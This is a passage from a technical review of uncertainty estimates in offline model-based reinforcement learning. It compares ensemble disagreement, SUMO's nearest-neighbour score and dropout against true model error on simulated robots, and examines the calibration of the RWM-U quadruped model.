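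The gap comes partly from the shape of the distributions. In Lu and colleagues' scatter plots, the largest predicted variance has a similar value, near the top of its range, for many steps. They measured this with excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and higher when a distribution has more extreme values. On Hopper's imagined rollouts, it is 2.9 for the largest predicted variance, 7.5 for the largest pairwise difference, 9.1 for the ensemble standard deviation and 25.4 for the ensemble variance. Penalizing by ensemble variance therefore gives a few steps a very large penalty, while the largest predicted variance, which MOPO uses, spreads the penalty more evenly.

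The score with the longest tail is not necessarily the best for training. The ensemble standard deviation and variance have almost the same ρ, but Lu and colleagues later found that either could produce much better policies than the other, depending on the robot.

Lu and colleagues also replaced squared error with the negative log-likelihood of the true next state, which measures how improbable that state was under the model. Under Transfer, the rank correlation for the ensemble standard deviation then rose to 0.93 on HalfCheetah and 0.89 on Hopper. These are the highest correlations in the paper, but they are weaker evidence than they appear, because some of the agreement comes from the model's predicted variance being part of both measures. If the errors are roughly as large as the model predicts, the other terms in the log-likelihood of a normal distribution are nearly constant, and the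 negative log-likelihood mostly follows the predicted variance.

### Errors come in spikes

Lu and colleagues measured the model's median error at each step across 30,000 rollouts and found that it rose with the number of steps on every dataset except HalfCheetah's medium-expert. They believe the exception arose because the trained policy had not managed to exploit that model.

In individual rollouts, however, the error stayed low for a time, jumped for one or a few steps, and then often came down again. The median error rises because these spikes become more likely later in a rollout. A model that has just made a large error may still predict the next step accurately. In one 100-step rollout from a Hopper model trained on medium-expert data, several uncertainty scores rose and fell with the spikes, ensemble variance most closely.

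MOReL's hard stop discards any accurate steps that would have followed a spike. Lu and colleagues suggest that a hybrid that penalises individual transitions but lets the rollout continue might work better. They note that one mode of M2AC does something similar by leaving out uncertain transitions without stopping, and they leave the design of a hybrid to future work.

However, recovery here means only that the next prediction is accurate or that the rollout has returned to familiar states. Suppose the model keeps Hopper upright at step 40 when the real robot would have fallen. Every later prediction may be correct for an upright robot, but the policy still collects rewards it could not have earned in reality. Unless the penalty at step 40 is large enough to cancel those rewards, training will favour the action that produced the error. The more a method relies on recovery, the more important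 it is that its uncertainty score detects the one bad step.

### Detecting the largest errors

Lu and colleagues tested each score as a detector of bad imagined steps, defined as those with squared error above the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile. They rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1, calculated its area under the curve (AUC) and average precision, and averaged the results over both robots and all their datasets. Each cell below gives the AUC first and the average precision second.

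| Score | Largest 10% of errors | Largest 5% | Largest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance | 0.89 / 0.50 | 0.89 / 0.35 | 0.92 / 0.20 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.90 / 0.54 | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.93 / 0.26 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.90 / 0.55 | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.93 / 0.25 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.90 / 0.56 | 0.91 / 0.42 | 0.93 / 0.27 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.66 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.21 | 0.73 / 0.09 |
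| Leave-one-out KL divergence | 0.59 / 0.21 | 0.60 / 0.12 | 0.65 / 0.04 |

The four leading scores are good detectors by AUC, and their AUC improves slightly as the errors become more extreme. The AUC of the ensemble variance rises from 0.90 to 0.91 and then 0.93, while its average precision falls from 0.56 to 0.42 and then 0.27.

The two measures diverge because only average precision depends on how common bad steps are. In 10,000 steps, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones produces 90 false alarms when bad steps are defined at the 90th percentile, which leaves 1,000 to find. When they are defined at the 99th percentile, it produces 99 false alarms, with only 100 bad steps to find.

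The baseline for average precision also falls, because random guessing has an average precision about equal to the share of bad steps, which is 0.10, 0.05 or 0.01 here. The ensemble variance is between five and six times better than guessing for the largest 10% of errors and 27 times better for the largest 1%, so its scores are more informative about extreme errors than moderate ones. Catching most of the worst 1% would still mean accepting many false alarms.

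The labels are also relative, because a percentile cutoff marks the same share of steps as bad whether the model was accurate throughout or wrong almost everywhere. The worst 1% of errors may be harmless on a dataset where the model does well, while a step below the 90th percentile could still mislead the policy on a dataset where it does badly. The results show that the scores can pick out the worst steps within a set of rollouts, but not that a fixed threshold separates safe predictions from unsafe ones.

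### Distance from the data is a different quantity

Ensemble methods are usually described as keeping the policy close to the data. Lu and colleagues tested this separately. For each imagined state-action pair, they measured the distance to the nearest pair in the training dataset. They then repeated the detection test, counting a step as an event if it was among the farthest 10%, 5% or 1% from the data. The results below are for the ensemble standard deviation, again with AUC first and average precision second.

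| Event to detect | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model error | 0.90 / 0.55 | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.93 / 0.25 |
| Large distance from the data | 0.79 / 0.38 | 0.83 / 0.31 | 0.90 / 0.18 |

Disagreement and the other three leading scores detect error better than they detect distance, although their AUCs for the two are close for the most extreme cases. Log-likelihood variance and leave-one-out divergence detect distance better than error at every percentile, but they still detect distance less well than the leading scores.

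In one Hopper rollout, the model's error did not track distance from the training data. The error spiked while the imagined states closely resembled the data, and later the predictions were accurate even though the states were far from it. Lu and colleagues also saw that stretches far from the data tended to follow an error spike. This order makes sense if a single bad prediction moves the rollout into states unlike the training data, where the model may or may not predict well.

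They relate the weaker detection of distance to feature collapse, a known problem where a neural network maps inputs that are far apart to nearly the same internal representation. If every member of the ensemble represents a strange posture almost identically to a familiar one, each will make similar predictions for both. Those predictions will be right, and the low uncertainty score correct, if the two postures behave alike, but if they don't, all the members could be wrong together.

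Low uncertainty far from the data is arguably a strength in an offline method, because a policy that may only repeat what the data contain cannot improve much on them. Lu and colleagues suggest that model-based methods may owe their success to imagined transitions that lie outside the dataset but are still accurate. They contrast this with methods that use no dynamics model and penalise actions outside the dataset, even when the results are predictable. This argument depends on the model's predictions being accurate. Because ensemble uncertainty can be low far from the data, a low score is not evidence that a robot is in a familiar state.

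### More members do not reliably help

If disagreement is a noisy estimate of error, adding models to the ensemble should improve it. Researchers had mostly chosen the number of models by habit. A common recipe trains seven and generates transitions with the five that perform best on held-out data. MOPO follows this recipe but computes the penalty with all seven, while MOReL uses four models for both purposes. Lu and colleagues varied the number and measured how this affected the uncertainty scores and their correlations with true error.

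Some scores change with the number of ensemble members even when the state and action stay the same. A maximum never falls as members are added. If the members' predictions for one variable are random draws from a normal distribution, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is about 31% larger with seven members than with four, while their expected standard deviation is only about 11% larger. In the experiments, the largest predicted variance, the largest pairwise difference and the leave-one-out divergence were all unstable as the number of members changed, while the ensemble standard deviation and variance were much more stable. A penalty weight chosen for a small ensemble could therefore be too large for a bigger one if the score takes a maximum.

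Lu and colleagues found that adding ensemble members improved the correlation in some settings and reduced it in others, depending on the robot, the dataset and the score. For Hopper's imagined rollouts, no number of members worked best overall. Sometimes ρ rose while r fell, especially for MOPO's score. In those cases, the extra members improved the ranking but changed the distribution of scores so that it fitted a straight line less well.

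Such a limit is expected if the ensemble members share some of their error, because adding members does not remove shared error. Lu and colleagues conclude that the number of members should be tuned, like the penalty weight and the rollout horizon, but choosing it by correlation with true error requires a simulator.

### Repetition on a third robot

In *SUMO*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2024) came closest to repeating the True Model-Based test. They used 15 D4RL datasets, five each for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The original correlation tests did not include Walker2d. For each dataset, they trained an ensemble and then a policy inside it with no penalty. They ran the policy from 100 starting states for 100 steps each and replayed the resulting 10,000 imagined transitions in the simulator. They tested three of the six ensemble scores and averaged the results over five runs.

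The table compares the rank correlations in the two studies. The figures for Qiao and colleagues are averages over the five datasets from each robot.

| Score | Hopper, Lu and colleagues | Hopper, Qiao and colleagues | HalfCheetah, Lu and colleagues | HalfCheetah, Qiao and colleagues | Walker2d, Qiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
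| Largest pairwise difference | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Leave-one-out KL divergence | 0.22 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The Hopper results agree well, and the leave-one-out divergence is weak on all three robots. The agreement is more convincing because Qiao and colleagues ran the comparison to support a rival score, based on distance to the dataset, and had no reason to favour the ensembles. Their higher figures for HalfCheetah may reflect a milder test, because they did not select the policies that exploited the model most. They also used a later version of the datasets.

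Their linear correlations are also higher, averaging about 0.64 for the largest pairwise difference, compared with 0.52 and 0.55 in the original study. This is probably partly because the two studies defined error differently. Qiao and colleagues used the distance between the predicted and true states, while Lu and colleagues used the squared error, which stretches the largest errors and makes a straight-line fit harder. Squaring the errors does not affect ρ because it leaves their order the same.

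Qiao and colleagues also report each dataset separately, which shows differences hidden by the original averages. The rank correlation for the largest pairwise difference ranges from 0.58 on HalfCheetah's random data to 0.85 on Hopper's random data, so both its worst and best results came from the same type of dataset. This score did better than the largest predicted variance on nine of the 15 datasets and worse on the other six. Someone with a single offline dataset therefore cannot assume that the average applies to it.

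The repetition does not cover the ensemble standard deviation, which had the highest rank correlations in the original study, so the evidence for it under True Model-Based still comes only from Hopper and HalfCheetah. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a learned model of a four-legged robot. It found that the ensemble's spread ranked errors better than the number of steps into the forecast did, but the errors were larger than the spread implied.

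## Ensembles compared with other error signals

An ensemble's uncertainty at an unfamiliar state is extrapolated by neural networks, so it may be unreliable where training depends on it. Distance to the dataset avoids this problem because an algorithm can always compute how far an imagined transition lies from the recorded ones. But distance alone doesn't reflect how hard the dynamics are to predict, and Lu and colleagues found large errors close to the data and accurate predictions far from it. Qiao and colleagues designed their alternative score, SUMO, to measure distance in a way that also depends on the model's predictions.

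### How SUMO scores an imagined transition

SUMO joins the state, the action and the predicted next state into one list of numbers and searches the dataset for the recorded transition with the closest list. If D is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the two lists, the score is

u(s, a, s′) = log(1 + D).

The method still trains an ensemble to predict next states, but it ignores how far the members disagree.

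Qiao and colleagues derive the score from cross entropy, which here measures how improbable the model's predictions are under the true dynamics. The true dynamics are unknown, so they use the dataset instead. If the nearest k of m recorded transitions lie within a distance R of a point, the density of the data there is roughly k/m divided by the volume of a ball of radius R. The negative logarithm of that density is log R times a constant, plus another constant. They drop both constants, use only the nearest neighbour, and add 1 to keep the score from going negative, which gives the formula above.

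The search should cover all three parts because the distance D to the nearest recorded transition can then bound the model's error. Suppose the simulator is deterministic, and that moving the state and action by some distance moves the true next state by at most L times that distance. D then limits how far both the true and the predicted next state can be from the recorded one, so the model's error is at most √(1 + L²) × D. With L = 3 and D = 0.1, for example, the error cannot exceed 0.32. Ensemble spread provides no such guarantee. However, L is unknown, and it may be very large when a foot strikes the ground.

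A large D does not imply a large error. For Hopper's untested kick, suppose the nearest recorded transition starts 0.3 away but ends 2.0 away from the predicted next state. D is then 2.02 and the score is 1.11. If the model instead predicts the outcome exactly, but the nearest recorded start is 2.0 away, the score is still at least 1.10. SUMO can therefore score a probable mistake near the data about the same as a correct prediction far from it, which discourages the accurate extrapolation that may give model-based methods their advantage.

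SUMO also leaves a gap between theory and practice. Qiao and colleagues base their guarantee for MOPO with SUMO on MOPO's own theorem, which requires a score that never falls below the true error. They prove that a score that includes the next state is at least as large as one based on distance in state and action alone, but they do not prove that either score is at least as large as the error.

### SUMO's correlation with true error

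The table gives ρ and then r for each dataset in Qiao and colleagues' replay test. It omits the leave-one-out divergence, whose correlations were weak throughout.

| Dataset | Largest predicted variance | Largest pairwise difference | SUMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 0.63 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.47 | 0.84 / 0.83 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.82 / 0.68 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 0.69 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.57 | 0.84 / 0.77 |
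| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.88 / 0.81 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.68 |
| Hopper random | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.74 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.87 / 0.80 |
| Hopper medium | 0.74 / 0.66 | 0.70 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.79 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.68 |
| Hopper expert | 0.73 / 0.64 | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.86 / 0.80 |
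| Walker2d random | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.73 / 0.70 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.65 / 0.59 | 0.88 / 0.86 |
| Walker2d medium | 0.68 / 0.56 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.84 / 0.80 |
| Walker2d expert | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.65 / 0.58 | 0.83 / 0.76 |

SUMO's ρ averages 0.83, compared with 0.71 for the largest pairwise difference and 0.70 for the largest predicted variance. Under the same joint-normal assumption as before, SUMO would order about 82% of random pairs of steps correctly, compared with about 76% for the pairwise difference.

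Qiao and colleagues report that SUMO has the best ρ or r on 12 of the 15 datasets. This count is lenient because leading on either coefficient is enough. SUMO leads on ρ in 11 datasets, on r in 11, and on both in 10, so a stricter count would change the result only slightly. The comparison is demanding in one respect, since SUMO must beat the best ensemble score on each dataset.

No dataset type is consistently worst for the ensembles. Averaged over the three robots, the pairwise difference has a ρ between 0.70 and 0.72 on every type. The largest predicted variance is weakest on medium-expert data, at 0.67. The robot matters more than the dataset type. The pairwise difference does clearly better on Hopper than on the other two robots, while SUMO averages 0.82 or 0.83 on all three. Both ensemble scores have a ρ of 0.66 or less on HalfCheetah's random data and on Walker2d's medium-replay, medium-expert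 and expert data. SUMO's ρ is at least 0.83 on all four datasets.

The comparison with SUMO omits the ensemble standard deviation. In Lu and colleagues' test on imagined rollouts, the standard deviation beat the largest pairwise difference by 0.04 on Hopper and 0.03 on HalfCheetah. A similar margin in this comparison would remove most of SUMO's lead on Hopper but little of its lead on HalfCheetah.

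### The next state makes the difference

Qiao and colleagues repeated the test on six datasets, the medium and medium-expert data for each robot, with parts of the search removed.

| Score | Average ρ on the six datasets |
|---|---|
| Distance over state and next state | 0.56 |
| Distance over state and action | 0.63 |
| Largest predicted variance | 0.69 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.70 |
| Distance over state, action and next state | 0.83 |

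Distance from the data usually means distance over state and action, which tracks error less well than either ensemble score. SUMO's advantage therefore comes from comparing the prediction with recorded outcomes, not simply from replacing a network with a search.

Including the action in the search matters too, because without it the nearest neighbour may have started in the same posture with opposite torques. On Hopper's medium data, removing the action lowers ρ from 0.86 to 0.50, a surprisingly large drop given that the action supplies only 3 of the 25 numbers in the search. Other choices hardly matter. Using the fifth or tenth nearest neighbour instead of the first changes the average ρ by at most 0.02.

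### Better correlation and better policies

Qiao and colleagues also added SUMO to four existing methods and trained policies on all 15 datasets, with five random seeds each. Their version of MOReL ends an uncertain rollout without applying MOReL's fixed penalty. MOBILE, from Sun et al., measures how much estimates of future reward differ across an ensemble.

| Method | Average score, original uncertainty | Average score, SUMO | Datasets on which SUMO did better |
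|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 59.7 | 69.3 | 11 |
| MOReL | 70.7 | 75.1 | 10 |
| Adapted MOReL | 72.2 | 80.3 | 10 |
| MOBILE | 85.6 | 88.2 | 9 |

Policy scores rose on average, but datasets with larger gains in correlation did not tend to have larger gains in policy score. For MOPO, the gain in ρ over its original uncertainty score and the gain in policy score have a rank correlation of about −0.1 across the 15 datasets. On Walker2d's medium-replay data, SUMO raised ρ from 0.66 to 0.88, but the policy score fell from 74.8 to 70.3. On Hopper's medium-expert data, ρ rose only from 0.71 to 0.75, while the policy score rose from 69.1 to 88.1.

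Fifteen noisy comparisons are too few to rule out a modest relationship. SUMO also changes more than the ranking of transitions. In MOPO, Qiao and colleagues rescale the score so that its maximum equals the largest possible reward, which changes how severe the penalty is. In Adapted MOReL, they set the cutoff to the largest nearest-neighbour score among the recorded transitions, multiplied by an adjustable factor. Part of the improvement in policies could come from this rescaling and cutoff.

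### Distance in a learned space

Searching the dataset for every imagined step takes a lot of computation, and Qiao and colleagues name the increase with larger datasets and more variables as a major limitation. They suggest compressing the data first. Tennenholtz, Baram and Mannor (2021) had already measured distance in a compressed space in *GELATO*, though mainly because straight-line distance can mislead. In a simulated building with four rooms, two positions on either side of a wall are close in coordinates but far apart for an agent that has to walk round.

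Their method trains an encoder, which compresses each state into a short code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into a state. It then finds the shortest path between two codes. A path is long if the decoded state, or the decoder's uncertainty about it, changes a lot along the way. The penalty is the average length of the shortest paths to several nearest neighbours in the data. In the four-room example, the room farthest away on foot was also the farthest by this learned distance, but not by straight-line distance between the codes.

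Tennenholtz and colleagues judged the penalty by the resulting policies, not by its correlation with true model error. The policies' average returns were higher than MOPO's published results on seven of nine D4RL datasets. They were much lower on the other two, at 574 against MOPO's 1,063 on Hopper's medium-expert data and 2,560 against 4,114 on HalfCheetah's random data. Some of the seven wins are uncertain. On Walker2d's medium data, the average was 1,269 against MOPO's 518, but both had standard deviations of about 550.

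The results on simulated driving are more relevant to SUMO. Tennenholtz and colleagues trained on five episodes of driving per environment, including a roundabout and a busy intersection. The learned distance did much better than standard uncertainty estimates, while straight-line distance between codes did distinctly worse, although it had been competitive on many of the locomotion datasets. SUMO measures straight-line distance between raw states, so these results test it only indirectly, but they give some reason to doubt that its correlations on running robots would hold on other tasks. Computing the learned distance took about five times as long as using the decoder's variance.

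### Dropout in place of an ensemble

Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty without training several models. It makes several predictions with one network, randomly switching off a share p of the network's units each time, and uses the variance of the predictions as the uncertainty score.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) compares dropout with a five-member ensemble on data from ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. It uses uncertainty to limit the length of forecasts while training the dynamics model, rather than to restrain a policy. The model forecasts up to 32 steps, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. The forecast stops once average uncertainty across a batch passes a threshold, but never before the fourth step. As the model improves and its uncertainty falls, the forecasts should grow longer.

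Forecasts lengthened with the ensemble. With dropout at p = 0.1 or 0.4, they stayed at the four-step minimum throughout, and errors grew sharply at longer horizons. With dropout, forecasts lengthened only at p = 0.8, where the result was just marginally better than training with a fixed 32-step forecast. Zymla and colleagues prefer the ensemble because dropout adds a sensitive setting, the dropout rate. This rate directly affects the size of the uncertainty score, so the threshold, which they set from the uncertainty observed early in training, rose from 0.08 at p = 0.1 to 0.38 at p = 0.8.

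This is evidence that the ensemble was easier to use, but not that it tracks error better. Zymla and colleagues measured how accurate the model was after training, not how well either score ordered its errors. In a control experiment, they recorded the schedule of forecast lengths from the ensemble runs and used it to train new models without an uncertainty score. The new models were as accurate as the originals, to within the variation between seeds. The ensemble had found a good schedule automatically, but a score can do that if its average falls during training, even if it does not separate good predictions from bad ones within a batch.

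### Who runs the comparisons

The researchers who proposed SUMO and the learned distance reported favourable evidence for them, but they also chose the baselines, settings and measures of success. Weak baselines are unlikely to explain SUMO's result, given the agreement with Lu and colleagues on Hopper, but the omission of the ensemble standard deviation is a more serious concern. Tennenholtz and colleagues took MOPO's D4RL returns from the original paper, so differences in implementation could explain some of the gap between MOPO and their method.

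What counts as good uncertainty can also depend on the test. *VIPO* (2025), which introduces a method based on inconsistency in estimates of future reward, uses MOPO's score to compare its own dynamics models with MOPO's. It selects 1,000 transitions from Walker2d's medium-replay data, removes an increasing share of them before training, and measures uncertainty at the affected states and actions. This tests whether uncertainty responds to missing data, but a score that rises as data are removed could still predict error poorly, because some of the missing transitions are easy to predict from the remaining data.

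Most of these tests also use the same few running robots, whose states are described by a modest number of physical quantities. This suits a nearest-neighbour search, because similar numbers usually mean similar postures. Qiao and colleagues also tested SUMO on D4RL's AntMaze tasks, in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. It improved policies there too, although the methods they started from all performed poorly. An improved policy score does not establish that SUMO tracked the model's error in the maze, and the fifteen correlations in its favour all come from HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

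## Whether disagreement gives the size of the error: a quadruped robot model

RWM-U, a learned model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D, can be used to test whether uncertainty matches the size of a model's errors, which the correlation studies on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d cannot show. Zymla and colleagues also used ANYmal D. Policies trained inside RWM-U have walked on the real robot, so the penalty also worked in practice.

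### A penalty that worked on hardware

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) introduced RWM-U in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*. The model represents the robot's state as 45 numbers: the linear and angular velocity of its body, the direction of gravity relative to its body, and the position, velocity and torque of each of its 12 joints. An action sets a target position for every joint, 50 times a second. A recurrent network called the trunk, which carries a memory from one step to the next, takes the last 32 states and actions and condenses them into one list of numbers. Five small networks, called heads, form the ensemble. Each head takes the same list from the trunk and predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state.

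The penalty follows MOPO's form, r − λu, where u comes from the standard deviation of the five predicted means. It doesn't use the standard deviations that the heads themselves predict. The policy trains on imagined rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds of walking, much longer than MOPO's.

Li and colleagues found that whether the robot could walk depended on λ. In simulation, policies trained with λ of 0.5 or less earned high rewards inside the model, but under the true dynamics the robot collided or failed to walk. With λ of 2.0 or more, it often stood still or made only small movements. The real ANYmal D failed in the same two ways at 0.2 and 2.0, but walked stably at 1.0.

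They also trained policies on different mixtures of simulated and real data and measured normalised performance on the real robot.

| Policy | Score on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Offline, 1,000,000 simulated transitions | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| Offline, 800,000 simulated and 200,000 real | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| Offline, 600,000 simulated and 400,000 real | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| Offline, 400,000 simulated and 600,000 real | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
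| The policy that collected the data | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| Online training in a carefully tuned simulator | 0.88 ± 0.01 |

The best offline policy clearly beat the policy that collected its data. It also did slightly better than online training, but the two ranges overlap. Performance fell when real data replaced more of the simulated data. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of falls and other risky behaviour in the real recordings.

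These results are good evidence that a disagreement penalty can be useful on a physical machine. Li and colleagues go further and present disagreement as a measure of trust in the model, because it "closely follows the trend of the prediction error". They support this with a plot but give no correlation coefficient. They do not claim that disagreement gives a calibrated error range, and a penalty does not need one if λ can compensate for any miscalibration.

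### Testing the released model

Joyjeet Singh, an independent researcher, tested the claim in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, a preprint based on the code, data and trained model that Li and colleagues released. The data consist of ten 20-second episodes of one robot walking with one gait on flat ground. Singh cut them into 20 separate stretches of 400 steps. In each stretch, the model receives 32 recorded states and then forecasts the other 368 from its own predictions and the recorded actions.

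The recordings probably come from a simulator. All 12 actions are exactly zero at the start of every episode, which a trained policy network would not output. Singh points out that Isaac Lab, a robot simulator, sets the actions to zero when it resets an episode. If the recordings are simulated, the errors were measured on a simulated ANYmal D and don't include any further errors the model would make on the real robot.

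Singh's test differs from Lu and colleagues' replay of imagined rollouts in two ways. Its actions come from the policy that collected the data, not from policies that exploit the model, and its errors accumulate. Lu and colleagues measured the error of each step separately, while Singh compares the forecast at step 100 with the recorded state at step 100, so the error includes all the drift since the forecast began. The two definitions of error are the same only at the first forecast step.

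It is also unclear how well the released model represents the models used to make the robot walk. RWM-U's first author says the released code differs by several revisions from the setup that trained the released model. No file records which data the model was trained on, although some of Singh's appendices treat all ten episodes as training data. For a comparison with known training data, Singh rebuilt the model and trained new ensembles with some episodes held out. These ensembles were trained on about 8,000 transitions, compared with the six million that Li and colleagues used.

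### The ranking holds up

Over the first 100 forecast steps, the rank correlation ρ between disagreement and total error is 0.90. This is higher than any correlation with squared error that Lu and colleagues found, but the figures are hard to compare because this test is milder and its errors accumulate.

Forecasts tend to get worse as they get longer, so a score could correlate strongly with error just by rising with the number of steps. Singh checked this by also using the step number as a score, and disagreement ranked the errors better at every horizon of eight steps or more. Over the full 368 steps, the linear correlation between disagreement and error was 0.61, and it was 0.42 after removing differences between trajectories and between steps. Disagreement therefore helps show which moments within a forecast have larger errors.

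A second alternative to disagreement was the size of the model's predicted movement for the next step, which needs no ensemble. On 70 shorter stretches of up to 100 forecast steps, disagreement's correlation with the error was 0.28 higher. Over 368 steps, its linear correlation was 0.14 higher, a difference too small to confirm with 20 trajectories, although a later analysis using ranks did favour disagreement. In the ensembles that Singh trained, disagreement also predicted error better than the step number did on held-out episodes, at all four horizons tested.

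### The spread is far too small

The next table compares the released model's errors with its spread. Each row pools all forecast steps up to that point. For a calibrated normal distribution, the average absolute error would be 0.80 times the standard deviation.

| Forecast steps | Seconds | Within one standard deviation (correct: 68%) | Within two (correct: 95%) | Average error ÷ average spread (correct: 0.80) |
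|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 16.2% | 30.1% | 8.3 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 10.0% | 19.8% | 15.1 |
| 32 | 0.64 | 7.0% | 13.7% | 22.6 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 4.6% | 9.3% | 33.4 |
| 368 | 7.36 | 3.6% | 7.2% | 34.4 |

At these average ratios, a spread of 0.1 degrees in a joint angle would correspond to an average error of about 0.8 degrees at the first step and 3.3 degrees over the first 100 steps. To raise one-standard-deviation coverage to 68%, Singh would have to multiply the spread by 6.6 at one step, by 31 over 100 steps and by 42 over 368 steps.

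The one-step result matters most for MOPO's guarantee, which is about single-step errors. The model makes its first prediction from a true history, so accumulated drift cannot explain the low coverage at that step. A few awkward variables don't explain it either, because coverage is low across all 45. Singh also found that the released evaluation code pairs each state with an action one step out of date, which raises the one-step error by 55%. The figures above use the corrected timing.

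If the released model was trained on these episodes, the long-horizon figures may understate the ratio of error to spread on new episodes. In the ensembles with known training data, that ratio over 100 steps was about 35% lower on training episodes than on held-out ones. There was no clear difference at one step.

The new ensembles were better calibrated than the released model, but their spread was still too small. On two held-out episodes, coverage was 36% at one step and 8.2% over 100 steps. Singh cautions that these episodes provide only four separate trajectories, too few to settle any comparison with a statistical test.

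### Five heads on one trunk

Disagreement doesn't measure any error that all the members share. Singh found that 89% of each RWM-U member's parameters are the same in every member. Suppose the shared trunk produces nearly the same output for a foot that grips the ground and one that is about to slip. All five heads then receive almost the same input in both cases and have little basis for disagreeing about what happens next, even if each would have learned the difference with its own trunk. During offline training, the heads also learn from the same data, without separate random samples that might make their predictions differ.

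Singh measured the effect by training five complete models from different random starts. This halved the ratio of error to spread over 100 steps. Singh repeated the test with three models, testing on each of the ten episodes in turn, and the ratio fell by a factor of 1.8 while coverage rose by six percentage points. Over one step, the independent models' squared error was 2.6 times what their spread implied, compared with 7.6 times for the new ensembles with a shared trunk and 174 times for the released model.

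Removing the shared trunk may not account for the whole improvement. Five complete models have 3.5 times as many parameters as five heads on one trunk, and they also see the data in different orders. When Singh compared ensembles of matched size, separate training still reduced the ratio by a factor of 1.8, but four test trajectories were too few to reliably detect an effect of that size. Even the independent models' error exceeded their spread at one step, which would happen if they also shared mistakes from the architecture or from gaps in the data.

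### Why the spread does not accumulate

In the forecasts that Singh tested, the released RWM-U code averages the five heads' predictions at every step and feeds the average back to all the heads. This removes their disagreement before the next prediction, so the spread at step 100 measures only how much the heads differ when predicting one step from the same history. The later versions of Li and colleagues' paper, however, state that RWM-U effectively propagates uncertainty over long horizons.

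An invented example with two members shows the effect. Both predict a robot's position, and at every step the first places it 0.02 metres too far forward while the second is right. If both continue from their average, the forecast gains 0.01 metres of error per step, or 1 metre after 100 steps. The two predictions still differ by only 0.02 metres, so their standard deviation is 0.01 metres. If each member instead continues from its own predictions, the first ends up 2 metres too far forward and the second has no error. Their average is still wrong by 1 metre, but their standard deviation is now also 1 metre.

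Singh tried the second arrangement on the released model without retraining it. Coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. The average error fell from 33 times the spread to between 2 and 2.5 times, closing about three-quarters of the gap between them on a logarithmic scale. Separate rollouts also raised coverage for the other ensembles, as the next table shows.

| Ensemble, with each member rolled out separately | Trajectories | One-standard-deviation coverage over 100 steps |
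|---|---|---|
| Released model | 20 | 33% |
| New ensembles of five with a shared trunk | 20 | 42% |
| Three independently trained models | 20 | 48% |
| Five independently trained models | 4 | 60% |

Only the last result comes within ten percentage points of the correct 68%, and it is based on four trajectories. In the example above, separate rollouts work perfectly because the two members have different errors. If both had placed the robot 0.02 metres too far forward, their rollouts would have drifted together with no spread.

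### A loss that drives the predicted variance to zero

RWM-U's heads also predict a standard deviation, σ, but in the released model it is about 1,800 times smaller than the average one-step error, too small to make up much of the shortfall. In Abbas and colleagues' small networks, by contrast, a learned variance revealed errors that disagreement missed.

Singh traced this to the training loss. Instead of scoring how probable the true next value y is under the prediction, the code draws a random sample from the predicted distribution, μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise, and squares its distance from y. Averaged over the noise, the loss is

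average of (μ + σε − y)² = (μ − y)² + 2σ(μ − y) × average of ε + σ² × average of ε²

= (μ − y)² + σ²,

because ε averages 0 and ε² averages 1. The loss is smallest at σ = 0, however wrong μ is. Unlike the usual likelihood loss, it never makes a small σ costly where the model is wrong.

To confirm this, Singh trained the same kind of head on artificial data with known noise. With the released loss, σ was 22 times too small and did not follow changes in the noise between regions. With the likelihood loss, which the code contains but does not use, σ was on average within 2% of the true level. Switching the rebuilt robot model to the likelihood loss raised the one-step coverage of σ from 12% to 43% on the two held-out episodes, but coverage over 100 steps was still only about 10%.

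Li and colleagues had interpreted the low predicted variance as a sign that the environment has little randomness. A simulated robot may well have little, but this loss would have produced a low σ in a noisy environment too. The collapse does not affect the penalty directly, since the method discards σ, but it leaves RWM-U without a second signal for errors on which all five heads agree. The fault may be uncommon. Singh inspected 13 public code repositories and found the same type of head in 10, only one of which offered this loss as an option.

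### Rescaling the spread for each horizon

A spread that is too small can be corrected after training by comparing it with errors on recorded data. Singh cites Malik and colleagues, who recalibrated the uncertainty of a dynamics model for reinforcement learning in 2019, before RWM-U, and argued that useful uncertainties must be calibrated. This correction suits offline learning because it needs only held-out recordings, not a simulator.

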